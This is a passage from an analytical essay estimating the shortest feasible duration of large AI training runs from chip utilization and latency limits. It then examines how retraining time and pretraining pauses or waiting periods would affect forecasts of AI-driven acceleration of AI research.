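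In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations with NVIDIA's H100, utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. A run of that size would train a model with around 15 trillion parameters and need roughly 6 million H100s at 40% utilization. A developer could still finish a run of between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ operations within three months, but would pay for a growing number of chips that mostly wait for data.

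These limits are uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude. The largest possible run depends on the squares of the batch size, the number of layers and the latency, and the efficient limit depends on the fourth power of d. If the true latency were three times the assumed value, the largest possible run would be one-ninth as large.

### Why the batch-size rule matters so much

The table shows the largest efficient three-month run under different rules for how batch size grows. Epoch AI added the result for Zhang and colleagues' law, which appeared a few days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper.

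| Rule | Batch size grows as | Largest efficient run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | compute^0.17 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Zhang and colleagues | data^0.47, or compute^0.24 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| DeepSeek | compute^0.33 | 3 × 10³³ |

Small differences between the exponents have such large effects because a larger batch makes a larger run possible, and the larger run can then use a still larger batch. With DeepSeek's rule, the largest possible run rises to about 3 × 10³⁶ operations, which would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Data movement would then no longer be the limit, because nobody could build or power the cluster.

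Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call DeepSeek's rule rather optimistic as an estimate of the critical batch size. Many of the models it is based on were trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter, and all of these rules extrapolate from small runs over many orders of magnitude. A limit of 2 × 10²⁸ operations is therefore a cautious estimate, and better evidence on batch sizes could raise it a hundredfold.

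### The shortest duration for a given amount of compute

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fixed the duration and solved for compute. The durations below come from rearranging their formulas and do not appear in their paper.

A run of 10²⁷ operations, twice the size of Grok 4's, can train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. With batches of 4 million tokens, that takes 14.4 million steps, or 14 hours at 3.6 milliseconds per step. This is the latency limit, the shortest time the run can take however many chips it uses.

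The utilization limit is the shortest duration at which a run still uses its chips efficiently. In the model, the compute of the largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration, so a run with a twentieth of the compute can finish in 1/√20 of the time. The limit is three months for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations, so it is about 20 days for a run of 10²⁷.

The figures of 100 layers and 4 million tokens per batch are simplifications. For this amount of compute, the full model uses about 390 layers and batches of 16 million tokens. The two changes almost cancel, so the latency limit stays at about 14 hours. The table extends the calculation to runs of other sizes. Its last column uses the deeper models and the 20% batch size from Zhang and colleagues, which is 52 million tokens for 10²⁷ operations.

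| Compute (operations) | Utilization limit | Latency limit | Latency limit with the faster batch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 6 days | 4.6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 20 days | 14 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 10²⁸ | 64 days | 46 hours | 11 hours |
| 10²⁹ | 200 days | 6 days | 27 hours |

The faster batch rule also shortens the utilization limit for 10²⁷ operations, to about four to six days. The lower figure is Epoch AI's simulation result, scaled down, and the higher one comes from the simple formula. Such a batch requires 20% more data, which would lengthen each duration by a fifth.

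Both limits grow more slowly than compute, since

shortest duration ∝ layers × tokens ÷ batch size

At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, tokens grow as compute^0.5 and layers as about compute^0.13. If the growth in batch size cancels the growth in layers, the shortest possible duration grows as compute^0.5. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's batch rule gives an exponent of 0.47, and the rule from Zhang and colleagues gives 0.40. Across these three cases, ten times the compute makes the shortest run 2.5 to 3.2 times as long. DeepSeek's rule would lower the exponent to about 0.31.

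These latency limits assume a moderate batch, so a developer who accepts more wasted data can go below them. For 58 trillion tokens, the formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 220 million tokens and a minimum of about 260,000 steps. With 390 layers, those steps take about an hour, but a run close to that short would require many times the data. At the critical batch size, the run would take about two hours and use twice the data.

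In theory, 10 million chips could finish the smaller, 200-billion-parameter run in 100 minutes. Its million steps would take at least one hour, so latency alone does not rule this out. But the run's utilization limit is about a day and a half, so 10 million chips could not reach the 40% utilization assumed in the 100-minute estimate.

### How many chips each deadline takes

Halving the duration takes twice as many chips, and no extra chip time, until the run reaches the utilization limit. For shorter runs, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root or the cube root of the number of chips, depending on how many kinds of parallelism the run can still extend. Halving the duration then takes 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips, and so more chip time in total.

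The table applies this to a run of 10²⁷ operations on H100s that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second as long as utilization doesn't fall. The power figures are based on 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling and other equipment.

| Deadline | Chips (millions) | Chip time, relative to the first row | Power (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.32 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 20 days | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
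| 7 days | 6–7 | 1.4–1.7 | 4–5 |
| 2 days | 31–46 | 2.2–3.2 | 22–32 |

At the September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 per H100-hour, the 90-day and 20-day runs would each cost about $2.4 billion. The two-day run would cost $5 billion to $8 billion, assuming that many chips could be rented. Below about two days, latency also keeps an efficient pipeline from finishing in time, so the number of chips needed rises even faster and grows without bound as the deadline approaches the latency limit.

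### How far the estimate could be off

Solving for duration makes the estimate less sensitive to errors. If the compute limit is wrong by a factor of 100, the duration is wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, an estimated utilization limit of 20 days could really be two days or several months.

Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. With 100 tokens per parameter and the same compute, the model has less than half as many parameters and somewhat fewer layers, and it trains on 2.2 times as much data. Both limits become about 80% longer if the batch size stays the same, but only about 23% longer if the batch size grows as data^0.47.

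Bergsma and colleagues found that using more data per parameter can sometimes make training faster. They approximated training time as total computation divided by batch size, which matched their measured runtimes. More data allows a larger batch, so a small model trained on more data can finish sooner than a larger model with the same loss, if the extra computation is modest. Their approximation assumes that a smaller model takes proportionally less time per step. That is reasonable for today's steps of several seconds, but not near the latency limit, where step time depends on the number of layers but not on their width.

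The figures above are for dense models, but most leading models are mixtures of experts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count 20 tokens for every parameter, including those in experts that a token does not use. With the same compute, a model that uses one sixteenth of its parameters on each token therefore has four times as many parameters as a dense model and needs four times as many tokens. If the batch stays the same size, both limits become four times as long. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume in their simulations that the batch also becomes four times as large, but they had little evidence for this.

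Newer hardware does not necessarily shorten the utilization limit. Suppose a new chip does arithmetic twice as fast but has the same memory and network speed. To stay busy, each chip needs a block of weights with twice as many rows and columns, and must process twice as many tokens at a time. Only an eighth as many chips can work efficiently, and each is twice as fast, so the shortest efficient run takes four times as long. For this reason, the largest efficient run in the simulations was smaller for the H100 than for its predecessor, the A100.

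Faster networks help more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that specialized high-speed links between machines, which NVIDIA sold in 2024, could raise the largest efficient run to about 10³⁰ operations. The utilization limit for a run of 10²⁷ operations would then be about three days. If all H100s could communicate at NVLink speed and all delays fell by a factor of ten, the largest efficient run would be around 5 × 10³¹ operations, and 10²⁷ operations would take about ten hours. NVIDIA's 72-chip racks are a step in this direction, so the 20-day limit is probably too long for the best systems of 2026.

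Failures would lengthen the run. At the per-chip failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the 20-day run on 1.4 million chips would have about 13,600 failures, or about one every two minutes. If each failure stopped the run for 30 seconds, the stops would add almost five days; at three minutes each, they would add four weeks. A run at the utilization limit would therefore need the fastest recovery methods in use today, and perhaps better ones.

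### Why developers train for months

Real training runs take far longer than the latency limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a step in the training of Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds. The model has 126 layers, so the latency limit for a step is about 4.5 milliseconds, 1,400 times shorter. The utilization limit for the whole run, which used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is about four days. The run took around two months, according to Epoch AI, because Meta used only about 16,000 chips. Meta would have needed about 280,000 to finish in four days.

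Few companies have had that many chips to spare. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in Transformer, a publication on AI. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, 200,000 H100s would take almost five months. Using all 500,000 would still take 58 days, nearly three times the utilization limit, and would leave OpenAI no chips for serving customers or running experiments.

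Companies are adding chips quickly, but the compute used in the largest runs has grown faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, as of November 2026. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If both rates continue, developers will have to give each run a larger share of their chips or more time. The article in Transformer describes a third option, temporarily halting the growth of pretraining, and attributes a recent pause to the shortage of GPUs and to cheaper ways of improving models.

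Electricity limits clusters in a similar way. An efficient run uses about the same energy whatever its duration, so a shorter run needs more power. A developer who cuts a run from 90 days to 20 needs 4.5 times the grid, transformer and cooling capacity, and has to find another use for it afterward.

The final run also competes for compute with the research that prepares for it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* lists the other uses: running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, testing ideas, and training models that the company never releases. The analysis covers the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its R&D compute spending to final runs, as one might expect if companies that can copy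 the leaders need fewer experiments. Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI had only three companies to compare.

Preparation for large runs is also growing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the checks before a large run now use as much compute as training a whole model did 18 months earlier, according to *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻.

The leading American companies keep mostly secret how they divide their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited figures. In their invented example of such a disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to customers. A final run has to share the research compute with experiments for the next model.

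A developer that used all its chips for a two-month training run would have none left during that time for customers, who expect service every day, or for researchers, who would have to wait two months for results. Training on a fixed third of the chips for six months takes about the same total chip time and leaves the rest available for both.

### The longest run worth doing

Training for longer is the cheapest way to get more compute out of a given number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that runs become 1.4 times longer each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It based the estimate on 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Among notable AI models of all kinds since 2010, runs lengthened more slowly, by a factor of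 1.2 a year in Epoch AI's data.

The trend cannot continue forever, because a very long run ends with outdated chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who wants the best model by a fixed deadline. Starting later leaves less time but gives access to better hardware and algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g per year, then

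useful compute by the deadline ∝ e^(g × start time) × (deadline − start time)

The best run lasts 1 ÷ g years. At that length, the gain from waiting another day for better chips and algorithms exactly offsets the loss of a day of training.

In Epoch AI's later update, algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35. The rate g is the sum of the natural logarithms of these two factors, 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, so the best run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The rate of algorithmic progress affects the result most. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this rate, from almost 3 to 4 times a year, and a factor of 4 would shorten the best run to 7.1 months.

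A run that is too short loses more useful compute than one that is too long. If the deadline is a year away, a 12-month run that starts immediately gets only 6% less useful compute than the optimal 8.6-month run, while a three-month run that starts nine months from now gets a third less. By this argument alone, a company that buys chips for a single model should avoid short runs.

A developer whose budget is growing quickly has a reason to wait for more money before starting a run. In the original estimates from Sevilla and colleagues, this shortened the best run to 6.5 months. The reason to wait is weaker if the developer can add new chips during the run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case with growing budgets, better algorithms and chips added midway, for which the best length was 10.2 months.

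Renting reverses the conclusion, because a customer who needs only a small part of a cloud provider's chips can wait for better algorithms and lower prices, then train very briefly on many more GPUs just before the deadline. A large AI company resembles such a customer in one respect, which is that it has other uses for its chips before and after the run. If it can move them freely between uses, it loses little by starting late, and the case for runs of eight or nine months becomes much weaker. The nine-month figure is therefore better treated as an upper bound than as a prediction.

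*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compared the lengths of past training runs with the different bounds. The lengths were consistent with all but the shortest bound, but they did not support the idea that developers choose run lengths the way the model describes.

More training time can also stop helping because the data runs out. In Min's experiments with repeated text, neither more GPUs nor more time improved the model once there was enough of both to reach the lowest loss the training method could achieve.

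### What real runs show

The original 2017 transformer trained for 12 hours on 8 GPUs. Larger models soon took months, but publicly known durations have not risen steadily since then.

| Run | Chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (leaked figures) | about 25,000 A100s | 90–100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 16,000 H100s | around two months |
| ByteDance, described in 2025 | 9,600 | three months |

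Epoch AI's median forecast is that run durations will reach the 8.6-month maximum in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If durations grow by a factor of 1.4 a year until then, a typical leading run would last about four and a half months in mid-2025 and seven and a half months in December 2026. ByteDance's run was shorter, and so was the three months that Forethought assumed for a leading model in 2025. Neither is strong evidence against the trend, because ByteDance's cluster was small by the standards of the leading labs, and those labs now rarely publish durations. But no disclosed run confirms that developers have moved towards nine months.

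Competition gives companies a reason not to train for longer. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to allow time to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Training for nine months instead of four would delay such a company by much more than six weeks.

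For now, the number of chips a developer can spare does more than data movement or latency to limit how short the largest runs can be. But the margin may already be small. If the compute used in the largest runs has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. On H100s with ordinary networks, its utilization limit would be about 45 days, half the length of a three-month run. At the same rate of growth, three-month runs would reach the utilization limit in late 2027 and nine-month runs in early 2029. Larger batches and faster networks would postpone both dates.

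## What the minimum duration implies for AI that improves AI

In the retraining loop, each better model is also better at AI research. If this feedback were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating even on a fixed number of chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. Its 2025 research note used a short theoretical argument and a spreadsheet to estimate how much the wait for each new pretraining run would slow the acceleration. The spreadsheet gave a much larger slowdown than the argument, and neither accounted for the limits on dividing a run among chips.

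### Five doublings become six

The theoretical argument is stated in terms of doublings of software efficiency, each of which halves the computation needed to train an equally capable model. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but better AI systems also get more research done in a day. Forethought estimates that the second effect is stronger, and that the pace of research doubles after about five doublings of efficiency. This number is very uncertain and could be as low as two or higher than ten. A lower number means faster acceleration.

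Training adds a second step to each generation. Suppose a company spends nine months on research and then three months training a model, for a cycle of 12 months. Five doublings of efficiency cut the research to 4.5 months, but the cycle still takes 7.5 months because the training run is as long as before. To get the cycle down to six months, the company has to halve the training time too. It can do this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation in 1.5 months, instead of using it to make the model smarter.

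The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five. In a growth model of this kind, progress would become infinitely fast after a finite time:

time remaining = 1.44 × doublings needed for the pace to double × current doubling time

If efficiency now doubles every month, the time remaining is 7.2 months when the pace doubles after every five doublings of efficiency, and 8.7 months when it takes six. Forethought therefore concludes that retraining makes the acceleration take only about 20% longer. The effect is larger if the acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If the pace would otherwise double after every doubling of efficiency, retraining would raise the doublings needed from one to two, and the acceleration would take twice as long.

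### Why the spreadsheet gives a larger slowdown

The spreadsheet starts the day after a company finishes training the first AI system that can fully automate AI research. That run took 100 days and 10²⁹ operations. The company then uses half of the same computing power to find better methods and half to train the model further. A new method improves only the training that takes place after its discovery, so the original 100 days of training limit the model's progress for some time. The total training, measured in the operations it would have taken with the original methods, grows by a factor of 1.6 in the first 60 days, 2.5 in 100 days and 13 in 200 days.

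A second version of the spreadsheet has no retraining, so each discovery immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinity. Real progress would hit some limit first.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, 30-day first run | With retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
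| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the acceleration take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. The theoretical argument gave 20% because it assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, so their runs are already short by the time research is ten times as fast as today. The spreadsheet models a sudden, unexpected automation of research, in which research starts at about that speed while the first run is still as long as those of 2025.

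Recent training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the largest could last a year by about 2029, with a range from 2026 to 2036. If AI systems automated research while runs were that long, the slowdown would be more than threefold.

But faster progress would give developers a reason to reverse this trend. According to the formula from Sevilla and colleagues, the longest run worth doing would shrink from 8.6 months to about five months if algorithms improved twice as fast, and to about six weeks if software efficiency doubled every month.

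It may be hard to train a model of the size in the spreadsheet that quickly. For 10²⁹ operations, the utilization limit is about 200 days on H100s with ordinary networks, so even the 100-day run would use its chips inefficiently. Faster links between machines, or the larger batches that Zhang and colleagues' law allows, would lower the limit to about a month. Even on these fairly favourable assumptions, the 30-day case is close to the shortest efficient run of this size.

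### When one doubling no longer halves the run

Forethought's sixth doubling halves the training time only if developers can divide the run among enough chips. The note states this assumption and warns that retraining could slow the acceleration much more if the assumption is false. It doesn't say how much more, but the limits on duration allow an estimate.

The following calculation is not Forethought's. It assumes that a gain in software efficiency lets a developer reach the same capability with a smaller model and proportionally less data, at 20 tokens per parameter. It also assumes that the number of layers and the batch size change with run size as they do in the duration estimates, and that the hardware stays the same.

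As long as the number of chips limits the run, half the computation takes half the time. At the utilization limit or the latency limit, the shortest duration falls only as compute to the power 0.4 to 0.5. One doubling of efficiency then shortens the run by 24 to 29%, and

doublings needed to halve the run = 1 ÷ exponent

which is 2 to 2.5. Adding these to the original five gives 7 to 7.5 doublings before the overall pace doubles. DeepSeek's batch-size rule, with an exponent of 0.31, would make it about eight.

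The table shows how this affects the speed of a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI automates AI research. The last column assumes the low end of that range, a millionfold gain, and a starting pace of one doubling per month.

| What limits training time | Doublings to halve the run | Doublings before the pace doubles | Months to a millionfold gain |
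|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no retraining) | – | 5 | 6.8 |
| Number of chips | 1 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Duration limits, exponent 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 8.7 |
| Duration limits, exponent 0.4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 9.1 |

The duration limits slow the acceleration but do not stop it, because the shortest possible run keeps getting shorter as efficiency improves. They have a much bigger effect in the extreme scenario where the pace would double after a single doubling. A millionfold gain would then take 1.4 months without retraining, 2.9 months if chips limit the run, and four to five months at the duration limits.

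Developers would not reach these limits immediately. A three-month run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations, a plausible size for the largest run in December 2026, has a utilization limit of about 45 days. On the same chips, two doublings of efficiency would cut the run to about 22 days. The limit for that smaller run would also be about 22 days, so halving the duration again, to 11 days, would take two more doublings.

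A developer who is willing to waste chips can shorten training further by keeping the whole cluster on a run that has become too small to use it efficiently. Duration is then roughly proportional to compute to the power 0.85, based on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate of how utilization falls. At that rate, about 1.2 doublings halve the run, and the overall pace doubles after 6.2 doublings. The figures of 7 to 7.5 apply to developers who need the spare chips for something else, and to runs close to the latency limit. But a run that close to the limit takes hours or days, so testing a new model could easily take longer than training it.

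The effect of an improvement on the shortest duration also depends on what it reduces. Both limits are proportional to layers × tokens ÷ batch size. A method that halves the data a model needs, without reducing the batch size it can use, therefore halves the shortest duration. A method that saves as much computation by reaching the same quality with narrower layers hardly changes the shortest duration, because the run still has as many steps and each step has as many operations in sequence.

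AI researchers could also try to relax the limits themselves, for instance by looking for optimizers that tolerate larger batches. In *Auto-Research Arena*, AI agents given the goal of reducing the number of training steps for a very small model cut it by about two thirds. If such gains carry over to large models, the exponents above are too pessimistic, because they are based on fixed rules for batch size and depth.

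### Why a long run does not mean slow progress

A company that trains each model for three months can still make progress every day, because research continues during the run. Run length mainly determines how old the methods in the newest model are. For a discovery made at a random time that requires a new run,

average delay = time between starts ÷ 2 + length of a run

When three-month training runs are done back to back, a discovery takes an average of 4.5 months to reach a finished model. A discovery made just before a run starts takes three months, and one made just after takes almost six.

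A company can release new models more often by overlapping its training runs, but this does not necessarily shorten the delay. If it divides its chips among three runs of the same size, each takes nine months instead of three. The company still finishes one model every three months, and the average delay rises to 10.5 months. Running them in sequence is better until a single run can no longer use all the chips. With a 45-day limit and enough chips for three such runs, a company could start one every 15 days. The average delay would be about 52 days, compared with 67 for one run at a time, but could never fall below the 45 days that a single run takes.

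The effect of a delay depends on how fast methods improve. If software efficiency triples every year, it doubles every seven or eight months, and the best known methods are about 1.5 times as efficient as those used by a model that is 4.5 months behind. If efficiency doubled every month, they would be 23 times as efficient.

Even a factor of 23 would not stop research. If progress is steady, the gap stays the same from one generation to the next, and the company's AI researchers improve as quickly as its methods do. The gap widens if progress accelerates and runs do not get shorter. With a fixed minimum delay, progress can still speed up indefinitely, but it can no longer become infinitely fast at a finite date, because the speed of research always depends on a model designed some time earlier.

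Gains that need no new pretraining run, such as those from better prompts, better tools or more efficient inference, arrive much sooner. Forethought's spreadsheet leaves these gains out. It finds that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if the first training run takes 100 days, but this holds only if the omitted gains are modest.

### Whether compute or retraining will hold the loop back

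Some researchers expect a shortage of compute to restrain the loop much more than the length of a run does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person. In its model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come only from experiments, which also need compute. Both compute and the time horizon have grown at steady rates. The model explains this by making the horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the horizon would also grow half as fast.

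On this view, faster retraining would help little, because a company with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful experiments. But the paper acknowledges that its assumption about experiments is contestable and that this assumption rules out a software-driven explosion from the start. The paper therefore shows what follows if AI labour cannot make up for scarce compute, but gives no independent evidence for that premise.

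Retraining and experiments compete for the same chips, so shorter runs help only if they use less chip time or if the company can spare more chips from research during those runs.

The main argument that retraining will not slow the loop is that research is already speeding up. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

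This acceleration happened while pretraining a leading model still took months, so retraining has not prevented the loop from starting. But that is little evidence about a tenfold speedup. If algorithms used to improve by a factor of three a year and now improve twice as fast, efficiency doubles about every four months. A 4.5-month delay then spans slightly more than one doubling. At the speed in Forethought's spreadsheet, it would span four or five.

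Other bottlenecks could matter more than either compute or retraining. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the model from Lifland and colleagues to separate two kinds of research judgement. One is predicting whether a gain in a small experiment will hold at full scale, which an AI system can practise because results come back quickly. The other is judging whether a higher test score reflects real value, which is much harder to measure. If both improve at the same rate, the model's predicted date for AI that outperforms top human experts in nearly everything is June 2027. If the second improves only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month difference is larger than the delay from retraining in every case above except the slowest acceleration in the spreadsheet's 100-day version, where the two are about the same.

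### The pretraining delay of late 2026

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is a real example of a gap in retraining. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that the run would start in January, at least six weeks late. Research on new methods continued.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported the next day that the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities in the group's model is two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

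AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of such a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate afterwards, so a six-week pause delays progress by six weeks. In the other, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and the company catches up with it as soon as it trains again. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between. The estimate of two to three days is very close to full catch-up.

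A rough calculation shows how the loss could be so small. In six weeks, algorithms that improve threefold a year get about 13% better, and computing capacity that grows by a factor of 2.6 a year increases by about 12%. A run that starts six weeks late can therefore have about 27% more effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 27% gain equals 37 days of progress, so the late run is only about five days behind the trend. This calculation simplifies the reasoning, and the AI Futures Project's own model also simulates how AI speeds up research.

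The small figure could mislead because it compares the company's position with the trend only after the late model is finished. Until then, the company has no new pretrained model. If the postponed model would have been the first to have some dangerous capability, that capability could arrive several weeks late, because better methods would make the January model stronger but would not let the company finish it much sooner.

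The result also depends on how the model treats new methods. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a version that multiplies software efficiency by all training compute to date, so a new method counts as if the company had used it in earlier training too. In Forethought's spreadsheet, a new method improves only later training, so a gap in training slows progress more. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been sensitive to modelling choices before. Between April and December 2025, its median date for full automation of coding moved by roughly three to five years, mainly because of changes to the model.

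How Anthropic uses its staff and chips during the delay could matter more than when pretraining starts. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work that includes alignment. This could slow its research for much longer than six weeks, and an estimate for the pretraining delay alone does not include that slowdown. But research could speed up if researchers run experiments on the chips that would have pretrained the new model. A reader of StanislavKrym's post about the announcement also asked whether the company might have reached a natural break between two runs, in which case the delay would slow it even less.

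A delay that affects every new model has a much larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates the effects, using the AI Futures Project's model. The table gives Lifland's median delays alongside the paper's results.

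| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days (dangerous capabilities in general) | – | – |
| 14-day wait for every model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every model | – | – | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

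The waits add up because a generation that starts contributing to research later also delays every generation it helps to build. Even so, Gould and Bostock conclude that a 60-day wait would not provide the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates come from the same family of models, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

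The minimum length of a training run is more like a wait of this kind than like Anthropic's one-time delay, because it delays every generation that needs new pretraining. If physical limits made every run 60 days longer, the results for waiting periods suggest that this would delay superintelligence by at most about four months. The effect would probably be smaller, because Lifland applied the wait to every improvement in a model, and longer pretraining would not delay better tools or further training of an existing model.

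Blocking training, unlike blocking the use of a finished model, may also make the next model a larger step up from its predecessor. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that better methods accumulate while a company waits to train, and the next run can use all of them at once.

Limits on pretraining also leave open other ways to improve AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He acknowledged that such limits miss advances outside pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They supported it but expected other proposals to work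 better, partly because companies could game the measure.
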